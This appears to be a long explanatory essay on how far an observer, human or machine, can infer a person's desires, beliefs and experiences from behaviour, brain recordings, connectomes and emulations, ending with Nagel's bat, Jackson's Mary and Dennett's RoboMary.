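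Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Elena's behaviour in every situation is a million bits long. No account of her planner and rewards can be much shorter, because a few extra instructions would turn it into a program for her behaviour. But we can build all three accounts in the table from the million-bit program with very little extra code. The general version of the cake-lover, for example, gives a value of 1 to whatever Elena would do and 0 to everything else. All three accounts are therefore close to the simplest possible, and none of them allows her to make an ordinary mistake.

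The account most people would give is probably much longer, because it has to include Elena's biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of Elena would have to include how much of her behaviour is error of this kind. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her behaviour does.

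This part of the argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. Even a long account can be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If Elena's behaviour comes from a planner with certain biases and a set of desires, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain those same parts, and the three simple accounts would be slightly longer because they add to that program. This is possible, but brains seem unlikely to divide so neatly into desires and a way of pursuing them.

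Preferring the simplest account of a person's behaviour would hardly help to tell their desires from the opposite ones. We can turn any account into a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour by reversing every value and making the planner aim for the worst result. The two accounts differ by only a few instructions, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

### How people manage

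People work out each other's desires every day, and they often agree. Nobody in the café seriously wonders whether Elena hates cake. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that their theorem applies to people too, so people must be relying on shared "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observing behaviour. One such assumption is that people usually go for what they want but make certain familiar kinds of mistake.

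These assumptions vary from person to person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

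A machine could learn to predict what people would say about Elena, because what people say is also behaviour. It could then report that she loves cake, and almost everyone would agree, but it would still be assuming that people are right about her. Armstrong suggests that if a machine already understands human concepts, it may be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. The instruction would be short, but the machine couldn't have derived it from behaviour.

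The normative assumptions play much the same role as Lewis's principles, but Lewis thought that such principles help to define belief and desire. On his view, Elena can't be a perfectly irrational cake-hater, because a state that always leads her towards cake, and never gives her a reason to avoid it, isn't a desire to avoid cake. A machine that applied our concepts correctly would reject that interpretation. If the assumptions are guesses about a hidden fact, everyone could share them and be wrong. Both views lead to the same interpretation of Elena, but only on the second could it be wrong in a way that nobody could detect from her behaviour.

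### Would brain data help?

Brain data could help show whether Elena is a creature of habit. If nothing in her brain compared the cake with the alternative before she reached for it, that would be good evidence that she is. Telling the cake-lover from the cake-hater is harder. Suppose a circuit in her brain responds to each option with some level of activity, and her hand moves towards the option with the higher level. We could call this activity "liking" and describe her as a rational cake-lover, or call it "disliking" and describe her as an irrational cake-hater. The recording is the same in both cases, so we need an independent reason to choose one label, such as what the circuit does when people are in pain.

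Whether this counts as finding out what she wants depends on the view. For Quine, recordings could not reveal what "gavagai" refers to, because there is no fact about what it refers to. Lewis already includes the brain in the evidence, so recordings could show how Elena would behave in situations that never arise, or which of her internal states cause which. We would still need his principles to treat these facts as evidence about her desires. For Dennett, recordings might improve predictions, but they could not show that a pattern of belief is wrong if it fits all her behaviour. Recordings matter most on Fodor's view, since they might show which sentence-like representation Elena has stored, though someone would still have to translate it.

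### What a medical AI believes

Two formal results from 2025, both by researchers at Google DeepMind, give more exact answers for agents, human or machine, that pursue known goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an agent's behaviour in one setting reveals about its beliefs and choices in another. They made the observer's task easy by assuming that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, that the observer knows the agent's goal, and that the agent is right about the effects of its own decisions in the original setting.

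In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The AI then starts treating people who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. The table shows two theories the AI might hold about what happens next.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers on A / B | With second drug, theory 1: A / B | With second drug, theory 2: A / B |
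|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | poor | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | poor | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | good | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | poor | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

The theories make the same predictions about everything that happens without the second drug, so no record of the AI's original work could show which one it believes. But an AI that believed theory 1 would now prescribe B, and one that believed theory 2 would prescribe A.

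The original data still narrow the possibilities. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already have good blood pressure. Type 1 patients recover only on B, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points, and type 4 patients recover on either treatment. The other three types make up 60% of patients. At one extreme they would all recover only on A, and at the other only on B. The AI might therefore believe anything from a 40-point advantage for A to an 80-point advantage for B.

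The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. Suppose that 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and that 70% of all patients had good blood pressure and recovered on B, compared with 40% on A. Even if the second drug meant that all of the remaining 10% would recover on A and none on B, the overall recovery rate would be 70% on B and 50% on A, so the observer would know that the AI will not prescribe A.

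This follows from a general limit on inferring causes from observation, which also applied to the waiter and Maria's scarf. Patients who already have good blood pressure may differ in other ways from those who would get it from the drug, so only an experiment that changes people's blood pressure could show what the change does. Here the limit restricts what we can learn about the AI's beliefs, even though all its beliefs about its original patients are correct.

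Bellot and colleagues also proved that this kind of data reveals nothing about some beliefs. Suppose we want to know whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to another ethnic group. Its behaviour in the original setting is compatible with every possible answer. Behaviour also rules out nothing if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change but the observer has no information about how.

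Real observers usually know less than this. If the AI's own idea of recovery agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that count as recoveries, the range widens to between a 64-point advantage for A and an 82-point advantage for B. If its idea of recovery might be completely unrelated to the official one, the observer can't rule anything out. But knowing how the AI behaves in several settings, or something about what causes what, can narrow the range considerably.

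### Reading a model of the world from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, an observer can extract an accurate model of the agent's environment from its choices. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Here it means a list of probabilities for what will follow each action in each situation.

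Suppose a robot throws balls at a hoop. Before each round of 100 throws, the observer has it choose between two goals, scoring more than r times or scoring at most r times. If the robot picks "more than" for every r up to 69 and "at most" from 70 onwards, its chance of scoring on each throw is probably about 0.7. The robot never has to state this number, but it needs something that carries the same information to choose well. The procedure in the proof uses either-or choices like these.

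The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities. The agent must see the whole state and have at least two possible actions, and it must always respond in the same way to the same history and goal. It must also be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, and succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in each extracted probability is then at most

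√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability.

| True probability (P) | Steps (n) | Shortfall (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore carry fairly precise information, even if it succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. The last row shows that it may still be badly wrong about rare events, since the possible error is larger than the probability itself. If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

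Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

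The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Richens and colleagues study what an agent's choices reveal about the effects of its available actions. The two medical theories predict the same effects for A and B without the second drug, so this procedure would extract the same probabilities from both. If the AI could also prescribe the second drug, and were good at goals that required it, the procedure could recover that drug's effects as well. Even then, the procedure would not always reveal what causes what. Richens and colleagues note that when two things always change at the same moment, the probabilities almost never show which one causes the other.

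Neither result applies directly to Maria. Her world doesn't have a short list of states, she isn't equally willing to pursue any goal someone gives her, and nobody can look up how much she values each outcome. According to Richens and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's goals, environment and choices can help to determine the third. An observer of Maria knows only her choices, and has to work out both what she wants and what she thinks the world is like. Davidson faced the same difficulty in working out both what a speaker believes and what their words mean.

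The negative result applies to people more easily. If we can't determine what an ideal agent with a known goal would do in a new setting, we can't expect to do better with a person unless we know more about how her mind works or have seen her in more settings.

The positive result can apply to people in small tasks. The waiter could let Maria choose between €10 if the kettle boils within three minutes and €10 if it doesn't, then repeat the offer with other times. If she wins nearly as often as anyone could, her choices must contain good information about the kettle. That doesn't prove what she believes, because a woman whose beliefs about the kettle were all backwards, and who always picked the bet she expected to lose, would win just as often. Richens and colleagues don't claim that their theorem shows what an agent knows.

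## What would access to the brain add?

Even if Maria keeps winning her bets about the kettle, the waiter can't tell what she believes about it, because he sees only her choices. With access to her brain, he could record her neurons while she bets, trace the connections between them, and silence some of them to see whether her choices change. Nobody can do all this to a whole human brain, but researchers have done most of it to a worm.

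### The worm, forty years on

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of its neurons and their connections, which neuroscientists call a connectome. The map was not quite complete. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), it left a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly, and earlier attempts to fill the gap had assumed without justification that some neurons were typical of others.

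Benthall presumably had this worm in mind in 2014 when, posting as sbenthall, he wrote that the available computing power was enough to model a worm's internal structure. ChristianKl replied that this was trivially true, since one can model anything, even a cow as a sphere. Benthall answered that models of worms were at least much closer to perfect than models of humans. Another commenter, Elo, wrote that we don't know how a worm's internals work.

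Elo had a point. A computer of 2014 had ample capacity to represent and simulate 302 simple neurons, but a connectome doesn't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly and quickly it acts. Anyone who wanted to run a simulation had to guess the missing properties.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured much of what was missing. They engineered worms whose neurons switch on in response to a pulse of light and glow according to their activity. They then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the activity of the rest. By pooling recordings from 113 worms, they covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

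Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but many of these pairs showed no effect. The team also simulated the experiment, using the connectome and common assumptions about how neurons behave. The simulation predicted the sizes of the responses so badly that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. The match was still poor when they gave every connection the strength and sign that fitted best.

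Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through any connection on the map. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron for which the simulation predicted none. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. Their atlas was more useful than the connectome for predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an undisturbed worm.

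The atlas is also incomplete. The worms could not crawl during the recordings, and the engineered strain is sluggish even when free. One neuron's effect on another often varied from trial to trial, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition. Because the atlas averages over many animals, it may not describe any one of them exactly.

Current simulations still cover only parts of the worm. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report quotes the common complaint that there is "still no convincing digital worm". In 2024, a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, in which 136 simulated neurons steer a simulated body towards a target in a realistic zigzag. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares its simulated responses with the atlas, but only for a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. *Synchronization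 properties in C. elegans*, from 2026, leaves the drifting chemicals out of its simulations. Models also tend to leave out learning and changes in the animal's internal state.

People can predict and steer worms without such a model. *Machine learning used to understand and predict dynamics of worm behavior* (Clark, 2019) describes an automated method that used experimental data to derive simple equations for how a worm escapes from pain. In *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems* (Li, 2024), an artificial agent learned by trial and error to guide worms to targets by shining light on their neurons.

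### One rhythm from many circuits

Neural circuits can differ greatly and still behave in almost the same way. Crabs and lobsters have a small group of neurons that makes part of the stomach contract in a regular rhythm. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of the connections. About 450,000 versions produced a rhythm like that of real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different cell properties and connection strengths.

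This is an example of degeneracy, in which different internal arrangements produce the same function or activity. More recent simulations also show degeneracy. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits whose neurons start and stop firing in the same order and with similar timing. Across the set, seven of the 15 numbers that define each circuit still varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed.

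Degeneracy makes averages misleading. Suppose a rhythm appears only if the strengths of two connections multiply to 4. One crab has strengths of 1 and 4, and another has 4 and 1. Each connection averages 2.5, which gives a product of 6.25, so a model built from the averages would have no rhythm. A machine that had studied thousands of brains could get Maria's wrong in the same way if it relied on their averages.

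Measuring either connection would show which of the two crabs we had. We could also disturb the circuit by injecting current. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that doing this to a rhythmic network can shift its timing in a way that reveals the strengths of individual connections.

Hidden differences like these matter once someone intervenes. *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases* gives the example of tremor, which can come from a fault in either the basal ganglia or the cerebellum and look identical in the clinic. A surgeon would need to know which part of the brain is at fault, even though predicting whether the patient's hand will shake tomorrow doesn't require it.

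### A chip with nothing hidden

Even complete measurements may not be enough to understand a system. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. The Visual6502 team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and the wires between them. A simulation built from this map can run the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded these states while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed them with standard neuroscience methods.

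They began by removing each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only that game stops without it. The results would probably not carry over to other games.

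Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as neurons in visual areas respond more to particular images. But none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed was directly involved in setting the brightness. A statistical test for influences between parts of the chip detected some real ones and missed others. Another analysis, which looked for patterns shared by many transistors, identified the chip's clock signal but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

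None of the methods produced the kind of description an engineering student would give of the chip. The student would say that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then perhaps adds the contents of two small memory stores and saves the result. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Having a copy of the chip, predicting from it and understanding it are therefore different things, as they might be for a copy of Maria's brain. Jonas and Kording had a simulation that copied the chip perfectly at the level of transistors. They could also predict perfectly what the chip would do without a certain transistor, by deleting it from the simulation and running the game. But someone with only the copy would have to run every new case to find out what happens, and would not know that a certain group of transistors is an adder.

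The study doesn't rule out that someone could work out how the chip functions from such data. Jonas and Kording used only the start of three games. They suggest the removals might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single calculation. They also think the right hypothesis would be fairly easy to test once someone had it. A machine that could propose millions of hypotheses like "these transistors add two numbers" and check each one in the simulation might do much better than the methods they tried.

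### Wiring plus a task

Research on the fruit fly shows how much one can infer from a connectome with one more piece of information. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome showed which neurons connect and how many synapses (points of contact) each connection has, but not each neuron's speed and resting level or the strength of a single synapse. They assumed that all neurons of a given type had the same speed and resting level, and that all connections of a given type had the same strength per synapse. This left only 734 unknown numbers for a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

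They chose these numbers by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. They assumed that the real circuit also detects motion. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light increasing or decreasing, and the median prediction of the ten was correct for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two best-known families of motion-detecting neurons.

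The connectome and the task were both necessary. When the researchers left the unknown numbers random, the models still predicted preferences for light or dark well but predicted each neuron's preferred direction of motion poorly. When they trained models that specified only which types of cell connect to which, the predictions were poor.

Some degeneracy remained among the 50 models. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. It preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did best, but only slightly. Recording T4c in a real fly would be enough to choose between the groups, and would also settle the preferences of two other types of neuron that feed into it.

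In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings one needs, in general, once the wiring is known. They simulated a "teacher" network, which stood for a real brain, and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the teacher's connections but not the properties of its neurons and synapses. The connections were often not enough, and a student could perform the teacher's task with quite different internal activity. But when the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of its activity came to match too. According to the abstract of a 2024 talk on the work at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, the theory can also help decide which neurons to record.

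A rough count suggests why a few recordings can be enough. A network of 1,000 neurons has about a million possible connections. If we know them all and each neuron has just two unknown properties, only 2,000 numbers are left to find. Each neuron's activity also depends on the neurons that feed into it, so a long recording of one contains information about many others.

Recordings can sometimes reveal the wiring as well. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) recovered the connections in a simulated network of 1,000 neurons from their activity alone. However, it used recordings of every neuron, and the network's properties stayed constant. Both this study and the teacher-student study examined simulated systems, which contained nothing like the worm's drifting chemicals unless the researchers had added it.

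The fly method would be harder to use on Maria. We can reasonably guess that one part of a fly's brain detects motion, and a computer can score a network on how well it does the same. To train a model of the circuits Maria uses to weigh tea against a good night's sleep, we would have to specify the goal those circuits serve, which is close to what we wanted to learn about her desires from the model.

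### From activity to anatomy

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse, so researchers have concentrated on small pieces of brain. For the MICrONS project, whose main results appeared in 2025, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse while it watched natural videos. They then sliced a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, imaged it with electron microscopes, and reconstructed about 60,000 neurons and 500 million synapses.

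In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues built a model that predicts such recordings. They trained its core on more than 900 minutes of data from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal, such as those that account for where it looks, how running affects its brain activity, and how the core's output relates to each neuron's activity. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough for a typical score of 0.65, while models trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour.

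The model also predicted responses to stimuli such as moving dots and noise patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, its estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4° of the one measured in the mouse. But its core is a general-purpose network whose parts don't correspond to particular neurons or synapses, so the model isn't a copy of the mouse's visual cortex.

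More surprisingly, the model can help predict where a neuron is and what anatomical type it is. The model represents each neuron's use of the core with 512 numbers, which come only from the neuron's activity. From these numbers, a simple classifier could identify which of four visual areas contained a neuron with 68% accuracy (25% by guessing), and which of 11 anatomical types it belonged to with 32% accuracy (9% by guessing). Some of this accuracy could have come from differences in image quality at different depths, but the 512 numbers improved the predictions even when the classifier was also given the depth. In a related study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, neurons that responded similarly to the videos were more likely to be connected.

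Despite degeneracy, activity is a useful clue to structure in real brains, because evolution and development seem to produce only some of the possible arrangements. But the clue is weak. The classifier was wrong about a neuron's type two times out of three, and it had to learn from neurons whose anatomy microscopes had already revealed. A machine with recordings and anatomy from thousands of people might similarly make good guesses about Maria's anatomy from her recordings alone, but they would be guesses about how someone like her is usually built.

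### Decoding what people say, hear and see

Researchers have far less access to the inside of the human brain. Surgeons implant electrodes mainly in patients who might benefit from them, and brain scanners measure blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. Even so, researchers can now read some things from the living human brain quite accurately.

The best results are for speech. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues described a man who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. They had implanted 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that controls speech movements, and a computer displayed the words he was trying to say. On the first day, it got 99.6% of words right with a vocabulary of 50 words. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it got 90.2% right on the second day and 97.5% after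 more training. In 2025, the team reported accuracy of up to 99% in tests, at about 56 words a minute.

The man was trying to speak aloud, so the computer was reading behaviour that his muscles could no longer carry out. Silent thoughts are harder to read. Also in 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues asked four people with severe speech or movement impairments to imagine saying sentences without trying to speak. With the 125,000-word vocabulary, the computer got up to about 74% of the words right. It could also detect some of the numbers people were thinking of as they counted shapes on a screen, though nobody had asked them to say the numbers to themselves.

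Brain scans don't require surgery, but they reveal the gist of what someone hears or sees more easily than the exact words. In 2023, Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues trained a decoder on 16 hours of scans of each participant listening to stories. It could then roughly paraphrase new stories from scans of the participant hearing them. In 2025, Tomoyasu Horikawa reported generating written descriptions of video clips from scans of people watching them. The descriptions were good enough to pick the right clip out of 100 about half the time. When people only remembered the clips, descriptions from the best participants' scans identified the right one up to about 40% of the time.

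All these decoders needed data from the person whose brain they read. Tang and colleagues found that a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. In 2025, Tang and Huth cut the scanning needed from a new person to about an hour by aligning that person's responses with those of people they had already scanned. As with the shared core for mice, much of the data can come from other brains, but some has to come from Maria's.

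A decoder also needs labels. The computer learned which activity meant "coffee" because the man tried to say "coffee" when the researchers asked him to, and the scanner studies relied on knowing which story or clip each person was following. Experimenters can choose words and pictures in this way, but they can't give Maria a belief and record what her brain does when she has it. They could ask her what she believes and use her answers as labels, but then the decoder would learn to predict her answers, including any that are wrong. Such a decoder could be very useful if she stopped speaking or started lying, but it would not settle whether Elena loves cake.

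### Memories in a preserved brain

Recordings capture only what the brain is doing at the time, and Maria isn't thinking about most of what she knows when the waiter speaks. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, with no major effect on their long-term memories or personalities. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* also describes some evidence from worms that kept learned behaviours after researchers froze and revived them, but says that nobody has independently replicated this work.

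If the information survives while the brain is inactive, it must be stored in the brain's structure, where a machine might be able to read it. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including a group of specialists in how memories are stored. 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. Respondents disagreed about which physical features would have to be preserved, and in how much detail. Their median estimate was about a 40% chance that any long-term memories could be extracted from a static map of a brain's structure.

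These are opinions about technology that doesn't exist, so the figure should not carry much weight. But there are good reasons to think that memories might be in the structure and still be hard to read. Suppose a microscope shows that a connection between two of Maria's neurons is unusually strong. This might be part of her memory of a sleepless night after a late coffee, but only if one neuron has something to do with coffee and the other with lying awake. To find that out, we would have to trace both neurons through many others to her senses and muscles, or compare them with neurons whose role we know from recordings of living people. A single memory probably involves many such connections, and each may also be part of other memories.

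### Having a copy

A complete working copy of a brain might seem to make this decoding unnecessary. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's biological components and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Building one requires recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and combining both in a digital model.

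The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews twenty years of progress and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. According to an overview of the report, the main obstacle is a lack of good data, not hardware or algorithms, and nobody has recorded any organism's full brain at the level of single neurons. This includes the worm, since the signalling atlas covers only the head and combines data from many animals. The overview suggests that faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human about a million times as many.

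Mapping a large brain would be extremely expensive with present methods. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200–300 million, and having people check the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At that rate, checking the tracing for a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost roughly $9–26 trillion, though better software could reduce this enormously.

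The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the report, says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. The neuroscientists in the memory survey were less optimistic, with median estimates of around 2045 for emulating the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans. They also gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

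A simulation built only from a map of the wiring would not be enough. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls such a simulation a twin of the wiring, run in a single state under assumed dynamics, rather than a twin of the living brain. As with the worm, the researcher has to estimate what the map leaves out, and errors in these estimates affect the simulated activity.

Suppose someone overcame all this and gave the waiter an accurate copy of Maria. He could restart the copy from the same moment before every question, so that no question affected later answers, and collect a million choices between tea and hot chocolate. Small errors might make the copy drift from the real Maria over time, but it could still show how she was disposed to respond at the moment of copying.

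He would not learn why Maria ordered tea just by having the copy. He could question it about her reasons, but he could have asked Maria the same questions. To test inside the copy's brain whether she was afraid of a sleepless night, he would have to remove its belief about late coffee without changing anything else. He would first need to know which of the brain's 86 billion neurons hold that belief, and how they hold it.

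## Could the machine know what an experience is like?

Suppose the waiter solves that problem too. His machine now has a working copy of Maria and a correct account of every part of it, including which neurons hold her belief about late coffee and how they lead to her order. It can list everything that happens in her brain when she takes her first sip of tea. Two well-known arguments suggest that it still doesn't know how the tea tastes to her.

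### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) proposed that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He assumed that bats are conscious, since they are mammals, and chose them as his example because most perceive the world by sonar. They shriek and use the echoes to detect the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects. We have no reason to think that this feels like any experience of ours.

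We imagine other creatures' experiences using material from our own. If you picture yourself with webbed arms and poor eyesight, hanging upside down in an attic, you learn only what it would be like for you to behave like a bat. To understand what it is like for the bat, you would have to take up its point of view, which you can do only if you are similar enough to it. Creatures with quite different senses can all understand the same physical description, however. A Martian without eyes could understand lightning, because there is more to lightning than how it looks, and we learn what it is by setting its appearance aside. But if we set aside how an experience appears to the one who has it, we seem to lose what we were trying to understand.

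Nagel thought physicalism, the view that everything is physical, might be true, but that we have no idea how it could be. He also thought that understanding another creature's experience comes in degrees. Some blind people detect objects by clicking and listening, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

If Nagel is right, whether the machine can understand what Maria's tea is like for her depends on the machine's own experiences. If it has none, or very different ones, it is in the same position as a person trying to understand what it is like to be a bat, however much it knows about her brain. His argument gives no reason to think that a machine with experiences like hers would fail.

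### Jackson's Mary

Frank Jackson's argument imagines a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has the same kind of brain as the people she studies. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from black-and-white books and television. In the 1986 version, reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), Mary knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything that follows from it about causes and the function of each state. Then someone lets her out, and she sees something red.

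Put in steps, the argument is:

1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a fact she did not know before.
4. So there is a fact about colour vision that is not physical.

In 1982, Jackson supported the second step by saying it "seems just obvious" that Mary will learn something. His argument goes further than Nagel's because it concludes that physicalism is false. If it succeeds, the machine's description of Maria is incomplete, and adding information about more neurons would not complete it.

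David Lewis rejected the third step. He held that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities: to remember the experience, imagine it and recognise it when it recurs. Mary gains these abilities by seeing red, much as people learn to ride a bicycle by riding one, and neither case requires a non-physical fact. On this view, the machine could know every fact about Maria's tea and even recognise from a scan whether she was tasting tea or coffee. But it would do this by measuring and calculating, and if it couldn't imagine the taste, it would still not know what the taste is like in Lewis's sense.

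The philosopher Michael Tye objected that Mary can know what it is like to see the exact shade of a rose while she is looking at it, even if she couldn't picture that shade an hour later or pick it out from similar ones. Lewis's defenders could reply that she has some ability while she is looking, but it is hard to say what that ability is, other than knowing what the shade looks like.

Other physicalists accept that Mary learns something, but think it is an old fact in a new form. A tourist may know that the oldest café in town closes at six, sit down in it without realising where she is, and then learn that "this café closes at six". She has learned something useful, but she already knew the café's closing time. Similarly, when Mary thinks "seeing red is like this", she may be thinking about a brain process she had already described in her notes.

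This reply defends physicalism but does little to show that the machine could know what an experience is like. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that the reply is compatible with an epistemic gap, meaning that the truths about experience can't be deduced from the physical truths by reasoning alone. The machine would know the fact about Maria's brain and could know that she calls it the taste of tea, but it couldn't think of that fact the way she does. According to Tye, thinking of it that way requires a concept that nobody can have without having had the experience.

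### A robot that works it out

Daniel Dennett rejected the second step. In *Sweet Dreams* (2005), he argued that people mistake the difficulty of Mary's task for impossibility. A few dozen words can tell someone who has never seen a triangle what to expect, and a novelist may need a few thousand to convey Paris by moonlight. Mary can read and understand ten billion words about red, and nobody has shown that these would not be enough.

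Daniel Dennett replaced Mary with a robot to show how she might work out what seeing colour is like. RoboMary is a Mark 19 robot with black-and-white cameras but otherwise normal equipment for colour vision. She learns how other Mark 19s encode a million shades and writes a program that adds the right colours to what her cameras show. She checks the result against the internal codes of other Mark 19s looking at the same objects. When she gets her colour cameras, she notices no difference.

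Dennett imagined a second version of RoboMary to answer the possible objection that she cheated by giving herself colour experiences. In this version, a lock limits her colour system to shades of grey. She looks at a tomato and goes into a complicated overall state, A. She then builds a model of herself without the lock and works out that the same tomato would have put her into a different state, B. B is the state that an experience of red would have left her in, with all the resulting reactions and abilities, and not the experience itself. She works out the differences between A and B and adjusts herself until she is in B. Dennett says that she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, although she has never seen or imagined one in colour.

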